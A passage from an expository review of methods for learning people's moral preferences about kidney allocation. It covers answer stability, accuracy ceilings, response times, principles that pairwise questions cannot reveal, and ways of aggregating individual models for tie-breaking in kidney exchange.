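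The model-stability split also has a problem with missing sessions. It uses a score summed over consecutive sessions up to the fifth, but only 132 of the 404 people completed all five. Someone with four comparisons that each score 0.5 would total 2.0 and look more stable than someone with two comparisons that each score 0.9, who would total 1.8. Averaging the scores instead of summing them would avoid this problem. The paper doesn't explain how it handled missing sessions.

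The groups are still useful for checking whether people with less stable answers are harder to predict.

### Prediction errors and how they grow

For each person, Keswani and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, with scores computed by a neural network, to 80% of the person's answers and tested it on the rest. The average error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the group that was unstable on both measures than in the group that was stable on both. An ordinary neural network gave similar results. With both models, the two groups that were stable on only one measure did not differ significantly from each other, and their error rates were 11 percentage points lower than that of the group that was unstable on both.

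The researchers also pooled half of everyone's answers and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on them. The gap between the most and least stable groups shrank to 0.05, but only because the pooled model made more errors than the individual models in all four groups.

To see whether models go out of date, the researchers fitted a model to one session and tested it on later ones. In the least stable group, errors grew significantly with the number of questions since fitting when the model came from session 1, 3 or 4, and fell just short of significance for session 2. A regression in the paper's appendix gives an idea of the size. These are its estimates for models from the first session, if its logarithms are natural ones:

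| Questions since the first session | Error, stable on both measures | Error, unstable on both measures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 27% |
| 240 | 17% | 31% |

Errors did grow, but the gap between the groups was already 12 points after 10 questions, and it was 14 points after 240. Models of the least stable people were poor from the start, which points mainly to noise, or to ways of deciding that the model can't represent. If changing principles were the main reason these people are hard to predict, a new model should do nearly as well for them as for anyone else and then get worse.

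### The accuracy ceiling

No model can predict an answer that the person would not reliably repeat. If someone picks patient A over patient B 85% of the time, the best possible prediction is A, and it will be right 85% of the time. The *accuracy ceiling* is the average of these best rates over all the test pairs:

*accuracy ceiling = average of the larger of P(A) and P(B).*

Suppose a test has 60 easy pairs, on which a person gives their usual answer 99% of the time, and 40 hard pairs, on which they give it 85% of the time. A model's highest possible expected accuracy is 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 85%, or 93.4%, so a model with 90% accuracy is 3.4 points below this ceiling. For another person, whose ceiling is 75%, a model with 73% accuracy is only 2 points below it, despite a much higher error rate. Much of the 16-point gap between the groups may reflect different ceilings rather than worse models.

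Several methods predict kidney choices with about 90% accuracy. The random forests of Boerstler and colleagues averaged 91% in the first study and 89% in the second, with individual participants ranging from 72% to 97%. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, fitted three kinds of model to what appear to be the same data, and the individual models averaged between 89% and 92%. The similar results from such different methods suggest that 90% may be near the ceiling, but the methods could also share a weakness.

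The six repeated pairs in the second study had an average response stability of 93%, so a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would be right 93% of the time on those pairs. But the random pairs have a different mix of easy and hard choices. If participants agree on which direction is better for each feature, only about one random pair in six has a patient who is at least as good as the other on every feature. The rest involve trade-offs. If all the trade-offs were as hard as the controversial pairs, the ceiling on a model's accuracy would be about 89%. That is too low, because the researchers chose the controversial pairs for being hard. If half of the trade-offs were easy, the ceiling would be about 94%.

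So models with 90% accuracy are probably within about five percentage points of the ceiling, and may be closer. A better account of someone's principles could therefore improve the predictions only a little, which helps explain why the two-stage model did no better than logistic regression.

The 90% may be slightly too high for new questions. In the second study, 12 of the 60 questions in each session were repeats. A random split of the answers can put the same pair in both the fitting data and the test data, so a flexible model could learn the person's usual answer to it. Neither Boerstler and colleagues nor Sheraz and colleagues mention keeping repeats on the same side of the split.

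Repeating a random sample of pairs would give a better estimate of the ceiling. If two independent answers to the same question agree with average probability *a*, the ceiling lies between *a* and *(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2*. With 86% agreement, for example, it is between 86% and 92%. Repeats within a session would give the ceiling for that day, while repeats a week apart would also reflect any changes of mind during that week.

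### Fatigue or settled judgment

In the groups with stable answers, later models relied on fewer features. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. Tired participants may have saved effort by considering only the features they cared about most. In that case, the earlier answers, which took more of the patients' circumstances into account, are a better guide to their views. Alternatively, since people often work out what they think by making choices, participants may have started by considering everything and gradually discovered that only a few features mattered to them. The later answers would then be the better guide.

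The timing makes ordinary fatigue a somewhat less likely explanation, because sessions were about 45 hours apart on average and participants had time to recover. Boredom with the whole study would not have worn off so easily. Researchers could check for fatigue by comparing the first and second halves of each session. If participants used fewer features towards the end of one session but more again at the start of the next, fatigue would be the more likely cause.

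Checking whether the later answers are more stable would not separate a change of principle from fatigue. A tired person who looks only at years gained will give very repeatable answers, and so will a thoughtful person who has concluded that only years gained should count.

The entropy could also have declined because participants made fewer slips as they got used to the survey. Noisy answers raise the entropy of a fitted model, so fewer slips would lower it even if participants considered the same features throughout.

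The right way to fit the model depends on whether the person's principles changed or their answers were noisy. Some methods give recent answers more weight, which makes sense if the person's judgment has settled, while others try to limit the influence of noisy answers. If the person's view hasn't changed, fitting only the last of five sessions more than doubles the standard errors of the model's weights compared with fitting all five, with no offsetting benefit.

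Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle the question and that researchers need to know people's reasons, which seems right. A researcher could find pairs on which a participant's early and late models disagree, show the participant both verdicts, and ask which one they stand by and why. The answer would still be another judgment from a single day, but the participant would have made it after seeing the conflict.

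### What response times add

Separating preference from noise is difficult even when a person's view does not change over time. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) points out that we cannot infer preferences from choices without assuming something about the noise. Suppose a participant's scores for two patients fluctuate. Patient B is ahead by 0.2 six times out of ten, and patient A is ahead by 0.5 the other four. The participant chooses B 60% of the time, but A's score is higher on average, by 0.08. A Bradley–Terry model would rank B first because it assumes the noise is symmetric.

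Whether the average score is the person's real preference is debatable. If the strong preference for A comes from an occasional bad mood, we might prefer to ignore it. But in models with noise, a score usually means this average, and the same choices are compatible with either patient having the higher average.

Response times can help because people usually decide faster when the options are further apart. In the example, the participant would choose A quickly and B slowly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a person's average score for A is at least as high as for B if

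*(1 − p) × F_B(t) ≤ p × F_A(t) for every time t,*

where *p* is the share of choices that went to A, and *F_A(t)* and *F_B(t)* are the shares of the A choices and B choices made within time *t*. In other words, A must have at least as many choices as B at every possible time limit. If a person chose A 60 times and B 40 times, and A was also ahead among the answers given within five seconds, within ten seconds and so on, the preference for A is established. In the earlier example, A leads among the quick answers and B leads overall, so the test draws no conclusion, whereas the Bradley–Terry model draws the wrong one.

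Stronger assumptions about the noise allow stronger conclusions:

| Assumption about the noise | From choices alone | With response times |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Which patient is preferred, if the test above succeeds |
| Symmetric for each pair | Which patient is preferred in pairs the person has seen | Also which is preferred in some pairs the person has not seen |
| Symmetric and with the same shape for every pair | Which patient is preferred in some unseen pairs | Also how often the person would choose each patient in those pairs |

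In each unseen pair, the person has compared both patients with the same third patient. If someone chooses C over A slowly and C over B quickly, they probably prefer C only slightly to A but strongly to B, which suggests that they prefer A to B. Because choices vary, the exact test compares particular percentiles of the response times rather than their averages.

Economists can also compare people's choices with the value those people put on each option, but they still need assumptions to separate preferences from noise. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) finds that weak assumptions about preferences and noise are compatible with a very wide range of results. To separate preferences from noise within a person, it uses a model in which both are normally distributed and independent.

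The test with response times requires many repetitions of the same pair, and no participant in the kidney studies saw any pair more than 20 times. A less demanding approach is to assume a model of how people decide and fit the weights to both choices and response times. In the *drift-diffusion model*, evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary for one option, and builds up faster when the options' scores are further apart. Ignoring response times reduces this model to the logistic formula.

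Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, estimate the strength of a preference by dividing the average choice, counting one option as 1 and the other as −1, by the average response time. Suppose a participant always chooses A over B, in four seconds on average, and always chooses C over D, in twelve. The ratios are 0.25 and 0.08, so the estimated preference for A over B is about three times as strong as that for C over D. Logistic regression on the choices alone would estimate both preferences as infinitely strong, because the participant is perfectly consistent.

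In a test on choices between payments at different times, the researchers fitted each person's model to 100 choices and predicted 40 others with an average error of 6%. This was better than fitting the choices alone. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly reports that, when a model is adapted to a new person, choices alone cannot always identify that person's preferences, but choices and response times together can if people decide as the drift-diffusion model assumes.

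Response times take almost no extra effort to collect, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes, but the assumption that faster answers reflect stronger preferences may fit moral surveys poorly. A participant who always favours the patient more like himself may answer very quickly, and the model would treat this habit as a strong preference. Someone who cares deeply about a choice between two patients may take longer over it, even when the answer turns out to be clear. The kidney researchers recorded response times but used them to study instability rather than to fit the weights.

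Response times may also help to distinguish wavering from a change of principle. A participant who firmly favoured A on Monday and B on Friday should have answered quickly both times, while one who found the patients nearly equal should have been slow both times. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants were slower on average when they answered against their usual choice. This fits wavering between nearly equal patients better than a switch from one firm view to another, although the average could hide a few participants who did switch.

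## Principles that single pairs cannot show

A participant can answer the same question differently on two occasions without wavering or changing her mind, if she thinks the right answer depends on who gets the other kidneys. Suppose a survey contains 100 pairs of patients, each with one patient from group A and one from group B, which might be two regions of a country. The A patient always gains one life-year more than the B patient. One participant, Nadia, thinks the extra year matters, but also that group B should get about 30 of the 100 kidneys. She keeps a rough count and picks the B patient 30 times.

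Nadia chose the longer gain 70 times out of 100, so a researcher who fits a single weight, on years gained, will get ln(70/30), or about 0.85 per life-year. The 30 answers for B will look like response noise. A program that gives each kidney to the patient with the higher score will then give all 100 kidneys to group A, which Nadia would reject.

The usual checks would not catch the mistake. The model always predicts A and is right 70% of the time. Because Nadia picks A in 70% of pairs that look identical, the accuracy ceiling is also 70%, so the model seems to leave nothing unexplained. Adding a separate weight for group membership would not help, since a model with fixed scores would still favor the same group in all 100 identical pairs. If the patients varied more, a bonus for group B might happen to give it 30% of the kidneys, but that share would change with the mix of patients.

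The order of the answers helps distinguish a participant who keeps count from one who just picks B now and then, because the one who keeps count will spread the B answers more evenly than chance would. The Bradley–Terry model ignores order, so it cannot use this information.

Asking how many of 100 kidneys should go to group B, across 100 pairs like these, would have revealed the principle. Someone who cares only about life-years would answer none, however many mistakes they made in the survey. Nadia would answer about 30, and the researcher could check that she accepts losing 30 life-years in total. The researcher could also show her the same pair twice, saying first that the last 20 kidneys all went to group A and then that they all went to group B. If her answer changes, it depends on how the other kidneys were allocated.

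### What makes a principle inseparable

Flanigan and Si define inseparable principles by how people judge whole decision rules, where a rule gives an answer for every case that could come up. They find what a principle favours in one case by comparing two rules that differ only in that case, one that picks patient A and one that picks patient B. If the difference in value between the two rules is the same whatever their shared answers in the other cases, the principle is *perfectly separable*. If the principle favours A given some sets of other answers and B given others, it is *inseparable*.

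Giving the kidney to whoever gains more years is perfectly separable. Flanigan and Si give three examples of principles that can be inseparable:

- *Proportionality*: each group should get a certain share of the kidneys. A rule loses value according to the squared distance between each group's actual share and its target.
- *Egalitarianism*: nobody should get too little in the long run. A rule is only as good as the average benefit it gives to the worst-off recipient.
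- *Equal treatment*: two cases that differ only in a patient's protected group, such as race, should have the same outcome. The value of a rule is the share of such matched cases in which they do.

Whether priority to the worst off is separable depends on what it means. Giving the kidney to the sicker of two patients is separable, because the survey can describe how sick both are. Making sure that nobody across the whole allocation ends up with too little is inseparable, because the other decisions could have left either recipient in the question worst off. Flanigan and Si prove this for every possible pair if there are at least three recipients, each recipient benefits only from getting a good, and every possible case sometimes comes up.

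### Which principles leave a trace

Flanigan and Si's smallest example has two recipients and two identical goods. We can think of the recipients as two hospitals, *a* and *b*, and the goods as two kidneys that could each go to either hospital. The table shows how good each outcome is under three priorities. The middle one is proportionality with a target of 60% for *a*.

| Outcome | Equality | 60% to *a*, 40% to *b* | Favour *a*, which treats my family |
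|---|---|---|---|
| Both kidneys to *a* | 0 | −0.32 | 1 |
| One each | 1 | −0.02 | 0.5 |
| Both kidneys to *b* | 0 | −0.72 | 0 |

For someone who cares about equality, sending the first kidney to *a* rather than *b* gains 1 if the second goes to *b* and loses 1 if the second goes to *a*. A question about only the first kidney doesn't specify where the second goes, so the two considerations cancel. Flanigan and Si call a principle *perfectly inseparable* when it favours each answer equally strongly in exactly half of the possible rules. Proportionality with equal targets and equal treatment can also be perfectly inseparable.

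Some principles, such as equality, provably leave no trace in pairwise answers. Suppose that a person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1, and that two kidneys are available. She values giving one kidney to each patient at 0.95 and giving both to patient *a* at only 0.10. But equality cancels out of every pairwise comparison, so only her weight on family affects her answers, which lean slightly towards *a*. Her answers are indistinguishable from those of someone who cares only about family and answers with ten times as much noise. The fitted rule therefore gives both kidneys to *a*.

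Asking her more pairwise questions would only make the researcher more certain that she prefers *a*. The proof already assumes that the researcher asks every possible pairwise question infinitely often. A better method of fitting the answers would not help either, even one designed to look for equality, because a perfectly inseparable principle could have any weight from zero to just below one, and the weight would affect only how noisy the answers appear.

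The 60–40 principle affects the answers, but in a misleading way. Sending the first kidney to *a* gains 0.70 if the second goes to *b* and loses 0.30 if the second also goes to *a*. A person who averages the two possibilities favours *a* by 0.20. The same reasoning applies to the second kidney, so this person tends to pick *a* both times. A model with a simple preference for *a* fits the answers perfectly and sends both kidneys to *a*, although the person wanted one to go to each.

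In other cases, an inseparable principle produces answers that no set of scores can fit, including cycles. A researcher would at least see that something was wrong, but might attribute it to people answering inconsistently.

These results depend on Flanigan and Si's assumption that people answering one pair give no special weight to any particular way of deciding the other cases. A real participant may have a definite idea of how the other cases are decided. If Nadia believed that hospitals already neglected group B, she might choose B in all 100 pairs, and the fitted rule would give B every kidney. The theorem also does not cover her actual habit of keeping count, because it makes her answers depend on earlier questions. The exact cancellation comes from tiny, symmetrical examples, and it is unclear how closely a real survey would resemble them.

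Equal treatment is probably the least worrying of the three principles. A fixed score that ignores a patient's protected group gives the same verdict in any two matched cases, so the fitted rule can satisfy equal treatment even though the survey could not detect that the person cared about it.

### How people divide organs between groups

Surveys that let people divide organs suggest that views like Nadia's are common. In *Distributing scarce livers*, Ubel and Loewenstein (1996) asked members of the public to distribute organs among patients with different chances of benefiting. Respondents placed a very high value on giving everyone a chance, even when that meant saving considerably fewer lives. *Public perceptions of the importance of prognosis in allocating transplantable livers* surveyed prospective jurors, who divided livers between groups of patients with better and worse prognoses.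 They became less willing to divide the livers equally as the gap in prognosis grew, but even when the relative prognoses differed by 60%, less than a quarter gave every liver to the group with the better prognosis.

A rule that scores each patient on prognosis would give every liver to the better group as long as that group had patients waiting. The same pattern appears when the groups differ in whether patients have had a transplant before. *One and done*, a paper on repeated access to scarce medical resources, describes an American survey in which respondents preferred patients with better prognoses, but fewer than one in five would have given no livers to repeat patients.

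The format of these surveys may encourage people to share. Someone asked to divide organs between two groups may assume that the researcher expects both groups to get some, or may split them because the choice is hard. *Choosing vs. allocating* (Skedgel, Wailoo and Akehurst, 2015) compared the two formats by asking some respondents to give a fixed health budget to one of two options and letting others divide it between them. Patients' final state of health was the most important feature in both formats, but the order of the other features differed. The number of patients treated mattered when people could divide the budget but had no significant effect when they had to choose. Respondents who could divide the budget were not simply splitting it equally, since none of them equalised the money or the outcomes in every question. However, fewer people completed the version that allowed division,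 and their preferences were less consistent.

The jurors' answers also depended on whether they thought prognosis should be used for individuals or for groups. This complicates inferring a policy from choices between two patients, because a person may accept a better prognosis as a reason to choose one patient over another and still object to a policy that denies a liver to every patient with a poor prognosis.

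### What participants say they used

Researchers can also check a fitted model by asking participants how they decided. Keswani and colleagues did this at the end of their larger kidney study, with the 132 people who had completed all five sessions. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly an increase in each of the eight features had counted for or against a patient. They also ranked the features by influence and could describe their strategy in their own words. The researchers then measured how far each kind of report was from the features' influence in that person's fitted models.

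| Self-report | Difference between the four stability groups |
|---|---|
| Ratings | Borderline (p = 0.05); furthest from the models for people with stable answers |
| Rankings | Not significant (p = 0.65) |
| Features mentioned in the written strategy | Not significant (p = 0.25) |

The paper plots the distances but doesn't report a simple measure of agreement, such as how often the feature a participant ranked highest was also ranked highest by the model. The tests compare groups of participants with one another, so they can't show whether reports and models agreed. The groups would also not have differed if everyone's ranking had been equally far from their model.

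The rating scale may partly explain the result for the ratings, which is surprising because we might expect consistent people to describe themselves more accurately. Suppose a participant decides almost entirely by dependents, which have 70% of the influence in her model, and uses the other seven features only in close calls. If she rates dependents 3 and everything else 1, the researchers' method converts her ratings into shares and gives dependents 30%. She answered honestly, but the scale didn't let her show that one feature matters far more than the others. A close match, meanwhile, can be a sign of noise, as when someone clicks at random and rates every feature 2. Each feature then gets a share of 12.5%, which will be fairly close to a model fitted to random clicks, because such a model spreads influence widely.

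The researchers also used the size of each rating and ignored its direction. If a participant said that drinking counted strongly in a patient's favour but her answers penalised it heavily, her rating and her answers would appear to agree.

This exercise could not have uncovered a principle like Nadia's. The ratings and rankings covered only the eight features, and the researchers reduced each written strategy to the features it mentioned, so a sentence about giving everyone a fair share of the kidneys would have had no effect on the results. The written answers may be worth rereading for such remarks.

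### When choices and statements conflict

People sometimes reject in discussion what they seem to favour in surveys. *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation* reports on six focus groups held in Hannover in 2018, with 31 participants. The participants thought that, for reasons of equality, family responsibility should not affect who gets an organ. Yet in the American coin-flip study, participants generally favoured patients with more dependents. These were different people in different countries, so the results do not show that anyone held both views. But the same person could easily choose the parent of two when comparing a pair of patients and reject a bonus for parents when asked about policy.

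One reason to trust people's choices is that choosing forces them to make trade-offs, which they can avoid in general statements. When people explain their choices, they may also give reasons that sound respectable, or misdescribe how they combined the features, as many did in the study by Morris and colleagues.

A fitted weight reflects everything that affected a person's choices, including mistakes, guesses about missing features and a preference for patients like themselves. A stated principle is something the person is prepared to defend and a patient refused a kidney can challenge. Researchers who always trusted the choices over stated principles would also miss every perfectly inseparable principle, because the choices contain no evidence of it.

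Whether to rely on people's choices or their stated principles depends on what the model is for. Choices are the better guide for predicting a person's next answer. For writing an allocation rule, it seems right to let people's considered statements settle whether a feature should count, and to use their choices to estimate how much, since the kidney interviewees could not give precise weights. Even then, people should see what their stated principle would do before anyone relies on it. Nadia might lower her target of 30 kidneys when she learns that meeting it means losing 30 life-years, or she might say that the target is worth the loss.

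### Asking about whole allocations

Asking people about whole allocations is the best-tested remedy. Researchers have done this since at least 1984, when Yaari and Bar-Hillel showed people several ways of dividing resources and asked which was most just, as *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) recounts. Researchers can keep the pairwise format if each option is a whole policy, because a model can then give a weight to the share each group receives. Johnston and colleagues did this with policies for critical-care beds. *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions* reports a choice experiment in which the options differed in how they distributed health gains across income groups. Respondents generally preferred an equal distribution.

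People may find such questions hard to follow. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* classified 440 respondents by their choices between two health programmes. Only 6 cared purely about total health, but 144, about a third, preferred health gains for people who were already better off. That preference could be sincere, but it is surprising enough to suggest that some respondents misunderstood the programmes.

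The researcher also has to decide which facts about an allocation to show. If Nadia compares policies described only by total life-years and average waiting time, the researcher will still miss her concern for group B. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets* (2025), which had people compare whole budgets in pairs, leaves open which properties of people's preferences such comparisons can test.

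### Asking for reasons

That paper also suggests asking people why they preferred one option. Others have done so. Ubel and Loewenstein asked their respondents to explain how they had distributed the livers and what else they would have liked to know. In *A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice*, Whitty, Walker and colleagues (2014) had 24 adults talk through their choices about health priorities and found clear evidence that the participants were trading several features against one another. Keswani and colleagues used a similar method in their kidney interviews.

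The reasons people give can reveal a principle the researcher had not thought of, but they do not determine how much it should count. The Hannover focus groups agreed on many criteria for allocating organs, including urgency, the chance of success and waiting time, but none of the six groups settled on a final rule.

### Asking for priorities first

Flanigan and Si propose combining statements with choices, in a method they call *priority-aware learning*. It would work like this:

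1. Ask the person to describe in words how the rule should and should not behave.
2. Turn each priority into a formula that gives a value to any rule.
3. Ask pairwise questions, and ask why the person answered as they did.
4. Add any new priorities to the list and reinterpret the earlier answers.
5. Estimate the weights from all the answers.

For each pair, the researcher can calculate how strongly every priority *j* favours patient A once the other possible decisions are taken into account. Call this number *dⱼ*. Leaving aside noise and indecision, a choice of A then means that

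*w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … ≥ 0,*

and each further answer narrows down the possible weights *w*. A researcher who knew that a person wanted a 60–40 split could recognise that repeated choices of hospital *a* might come from that principle.

Nobody has yet tried the full procedure on people, and Flanigan and Si present it as a direction for future work. The procedure can only recover weights that affect the answers. For a perfectly inseparable principle, *d* contributes nothing to the choice between the patients, so the survey would still need questions about whole allocations. In the two-hospital example, a researcher also couldn't tell from the answers how much each principle matters, even knowing both formulas. The 60–40 principle favours *a* by 0.20 in both questions and the family priority favours *a* by 0.50 in both, so any mixture of the two predicts a preference for *a* each time.

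Turning words into formulas is also difficult. Nadia's "about 30 for group B" could be a target or a minimum. If B patients had the better medical claim in 40 of 100 pairs, they could receive all 40 kidneys under a minimum, but a target would bring the number closer to 30. Flanigan and Si suggest keeping several versions of a priority and asking the person about the difference when it would affect a decision. They argue that a rough version of someone's actual priorities may still be more faithful than an exact fit to a model that leaves them out. That is plausible for a principle as important to the person as Nadia's, though only a trial could show how often the translation goes wrong.

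### When a local rule may be enough

These problems matter less if the fitted model only breaks ties, as Freedman and colleagues proposed for kidney exchange, because the rest of the system would determine most of each group's share. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transplants require a tie-break between an A patient and a B patient. Coin tosses would give group B about 50 of those kidneys. A fitted score that always favoured A would give group B none, a loss of about 50 kidneys, or 5% of all the transplants.

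Whether Nadia could accept that depends on the other 900. If group B already gets its 30% from them, the tie-breaks can safely follow life-years. If it gets much less, the ties may be the program's only way to make up the difference without giving up a transplant.

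## Combining people's models and using them to allocate

A program that breaks a tie between two patients who need a kidney must pick one, even if the people whose views it is meant to follow disagree. How researchers combine those views can determine who gets the kidney. In an invented example, patient A would gain ten more years of life than patient B, but B has one more dependent.

| Person | Weight per decade | Weight per dependent | A's lead over B |
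|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Tom | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Lena | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose that all three answer many questions, in equal numbers, about patients who differ by one decade, by one dependent, or by one of each in opposite directions. Five ways of combining their answers give these results:

| Method | Weight per decade | Weight per dependent | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
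| Fit one model to everyone's answers | 0.67 | 0.64 | A, by a hair |
| Average the three sets of weights | 1.33 | 0.67 | A |
| Rescale each person's weights to the same overall size, then average | 0.33 | 0.67 | B |
| Count each person's model as one vote | – | – | B, by 2 to 1 |
| Draw one person at random for each tie | – | – | A one time in three |

The single model in the first row doesn't describe any of the three people. It gives a decade of life and a dependent almost equal weight, but Priya wouldn't give up any years of life for the sake of dependents, and Tom and Lena wouldn't pass over a dependent for any number of years. The model predicts a near-even choice between A and B, whereas Priya would pick A 98% of the time and Tom and Lena would each pick B 73% of the time.

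Averaging the weights favours A because Priya's weights are larger. She may care more than the others, or she may answer more consistently, since a fitted weight reflects both. Rescaling the weights removes her extra influence, and the kidney goes to B. More data wouldn't settle which method is right, because the choice depends on how much influence each person should have.

### Averaging a million models

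The largest attempt to combine individual models used the Moral Machine website, where 1.3 million people had compared 18 million pairs of driverless-car accidents. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, set out four steps:

1. Ask each person to compare pairs of options.
2. Fit a weighted score to each person's answers.
3. Average the weights of all *N* people: **w** = (**w**₁ + **w**₂ + … + **w**_N) / *N*.
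4. In each new case, choose the option with the highest score under the average weights.

Step 3 makes decisions faster. A car whose brakes have failed has a fraction of a second to act, which is too little time to consult a million models.

The paper's main theorem, which concerns step 4, treats the averaged model as a source of noisy rankings, as in Thurstone's model. If option A has a higher average score than option B, any ranking with A above B is at least as probable as the same ranking with A and B swapped. It follows that the highest-scoring option is among the winners under any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Nearly all common voting rules meet these conditions, so step 4 doesn't require choosing a particular one.

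But the theorem starts from the averaged model, so it doesn't imply that the average agrees with a vote among the people whose models were averaged. In the example above, the two disagree. Despite the paper's title, the individual models have already been averaged when a case comes up, so they aren't counted as separate votes.

A fixed average does have one advantage over a vote. It gives each patient a fixed score, so one patient's departure can't change the order of the others. A departure can change the order under the *Borda count*, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Suppose that half of a group ranks five patients X, U, V, Y, W and the other half ranks them Y, W, X, U, V. For every two voters, one from each half, X gets 6 points and Y gets 5, so X wins. If U and V then leave the waiting list, Y wins by 3 points to 2, although nobody has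 changed their mind about X or Y.

Nobody knows what 1.3 million people would choose together in a given case, so Noothigattu and colleagues compared the average with a Borda count of rankings sampled from the individual models. The two methods gave the same result in 98.2% of 3,000 test cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little of the information in the individual models, at least for these data.

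Whether those models describe the people is less certain. Each person gave about 14 answers and each model had 23 features, so some set of weights can nearly always reproduce every answer. When that happens, the best-fitting weights are infinite. The paper mentions no penalty to keep them finite, so the averages may depend partly on where the fitting program stopped. The researchers say that 14 answers may be too few. In their simulations with ten features, the combined choice from 20 fitted models matched the choice from the true models 84% of the time when each person answered 30 questions and 92% when each answered 100.

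### Letting individuals vary around a group

When each person gives few answers, researchers can use other people's answers to fill the gaps. Kim and colleagues did this with the Moral Machine data in 2018. They assumed that individual weights come from a common distribution, such as a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *τ²*, and estimated the distribution along with the individual weights. For a single weight, the result is approximately

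*estimate = k × (the person's own estimate) + (1 − k) × μ, where k = τ² / (τ² + s²)*

and *s* is the standard error of the person's own estimate.

Suppose the weight per dependent averages 0.50 across participants, with a standard deviation of 0.30, and one participant's answers suggest a weight of 1.10. If the standard error is also 0.30, *k* is one half and the estimate becomes 0.80. If the participant answers many more questions and the standard error falls to 0.10, *k* is 0.9 and the estimate is 1.04.

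According to Noothigattu and colleagues, this method predicted people's comparisons more accurately than fitting each person separately. But it also pulls unusual people's models towards the average, especially those of people who answered the fewest questions. If researchers then hold a vote among the models, some of the minority's disagreement has already been removed. That seems acceptable when an unusual weight is probably due to chance in only 14 answers, but less so when the person has a firm view and had little time for the survey.

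### Drawing a different view for each donor

A vote can also treat a minority harshly when the same disagreement recurs. If 60% of people would favour the younger of two tied patients, the younger patient wins every such tie and the other 40% never get their way.

Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, proposed a lottery over views instead. Using the answers from the earlier kidney survey, she fitted a distribution of weights across participants. The fit maximises the probability of each participant's full set of answers, averaged over the weights that the participant might have:

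*L = E[ P(answer 1 | **w**) × P(answer 2 | **w**) × … ], with **w** drawn from Normal(**μ**, **Σ**).*

Whenever a new patient and donor join the exchange, the program draws a set of weights from this distribution and uses them to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. The draw does not depend on the donor's opinions. As in the earlier proposal, the scores only break ties.

Freedman simulated five years of matching 50 times with each of three programs and recorded where each recipient stood in the ranking drawn for that kidney, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). The typical average rank was 4.06 without the survey, 3.66 with one pooled set of scores and 3.24 with the lottery. The lottery was almost bound to do best, because the measure uses the same drawn rankings that the program is designed to satisfy. More informatively, patients' chances depended less on their profile with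 the lottery than with the pooled scores.

The lottery has two weaknesses. It draws from a bell curve, so if participants fall into separate camps, with Priya in one and Tom and Lena in another, many draws will be compromise views that nobody holds. The program also adds a random error to each score, so some of the variety it preserves may come from inconsistency in people's answers rather than disagreement between them.

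Conitzer and colleagues, whom Noothigattu and colleagues quote, argue that a system combining many people's views may be morally better than any single person because individual mistakes cancel out. Averaging does cancel out careless clicks and odd personal habits, but it would preserve almost all of a prejudice that most participants share.

### From scores to transplants

Freedman and colleagues took the pooled scores from their survey all the way to simulated transplants. Their program runs in two steps:

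1. Find *Q*, the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, counting every patient equally.
2. Among the sets of trades that give at least *Q* transplants, choose the one whose recipients have the highest total score.

The researchers had good reason to put the number of transplants first. They never asked survey participants to choose between two patients of one kind and three of another, so the scores contain no information about such choices.

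The researchers ran the program on a simulated exchange in which patients and donors arrived and left each day and half of the proposed matches fell through, as many do in practice. Over 20 runs of five simulated years each, the program matched about 62% of patients, the same as a program that ignored the scores. The results could have differed, because which patients are matched today affects who is left to trade with tomorrow.

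The scores greatly changed who was matched. Without them, every type of patient had about a 62% chance of being matched. When the scores were used, a 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other health problem was matched nearly twice as often as a 70-year-old who drank heavily and had had skin cancer.

Nearly all of this difference came from pairs that are hard to match by blood type, in which the patient has type O or the donor has type AB. A patient with type O can only take a kidney from a type O donor, and a type AB donor can only give to a type AB patient. These pairs compete for scarce trades, so the program often has to choose between them. Patients in other pairs were matched at about the same high rates with or without the scores. Tie-breaking can therefore decide whether a patient with type O blood gets a kidney at all, so it matters more than the term suggests.

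### How exact the weights have to be

The fitted scores are very unevenly spaced, with the best profile at 1 and the next at only 0.236. To test whether the spacing mattered, Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. Patients' chances hardly changed, and several other sets of scores with the same order gave similar results.

When two solutions differ by a single patient, only the order of the scores matters. When they differ by two or more, the gaps between scores can also matter. Suppose the program can save either the best and the worst profile or the second- and third-best. The first option has the higher total under the fitted scores, 1.003 to 0.339, but the second has the higher total under evenly spaced scores, 1.997 to 1.993. Such cases must have been rare in the simulation or roughly balanced out.

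This partly answers a criticism by Noothigattu and colleagues, who think the main limitation of the kidney scores is that choice probabilities are used as measures of social benefit. That mistake would do little harm in this exchange, because the program barely uses the size of the scores.

It also means that the ranking was easy to learn from the survey. With three two-valued features, the order of all eight profiles follows from three facts: age counts for more than drinking, drinking counts for more than cancer, and drinking and cancer together count for more than age. Given the fitted weights for drinking (2.03) and cancer (1.23), the weight for age, fitted at 2.42, could be anything between 2.03 and 3.26 without changing the order of any two patients.

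Richer descriptions of patients leave much less room for error. A patient who would gain six more years ranks above one with an extra dependent if a dependent is worth five life-years, but below if a dependent is worth seven. The 60 answers in one session might not be enough to distinguish a value of one life-year from a value of twelve. With thousands of possible profiles, an error of that size would reverse the order of many pairs of patients.

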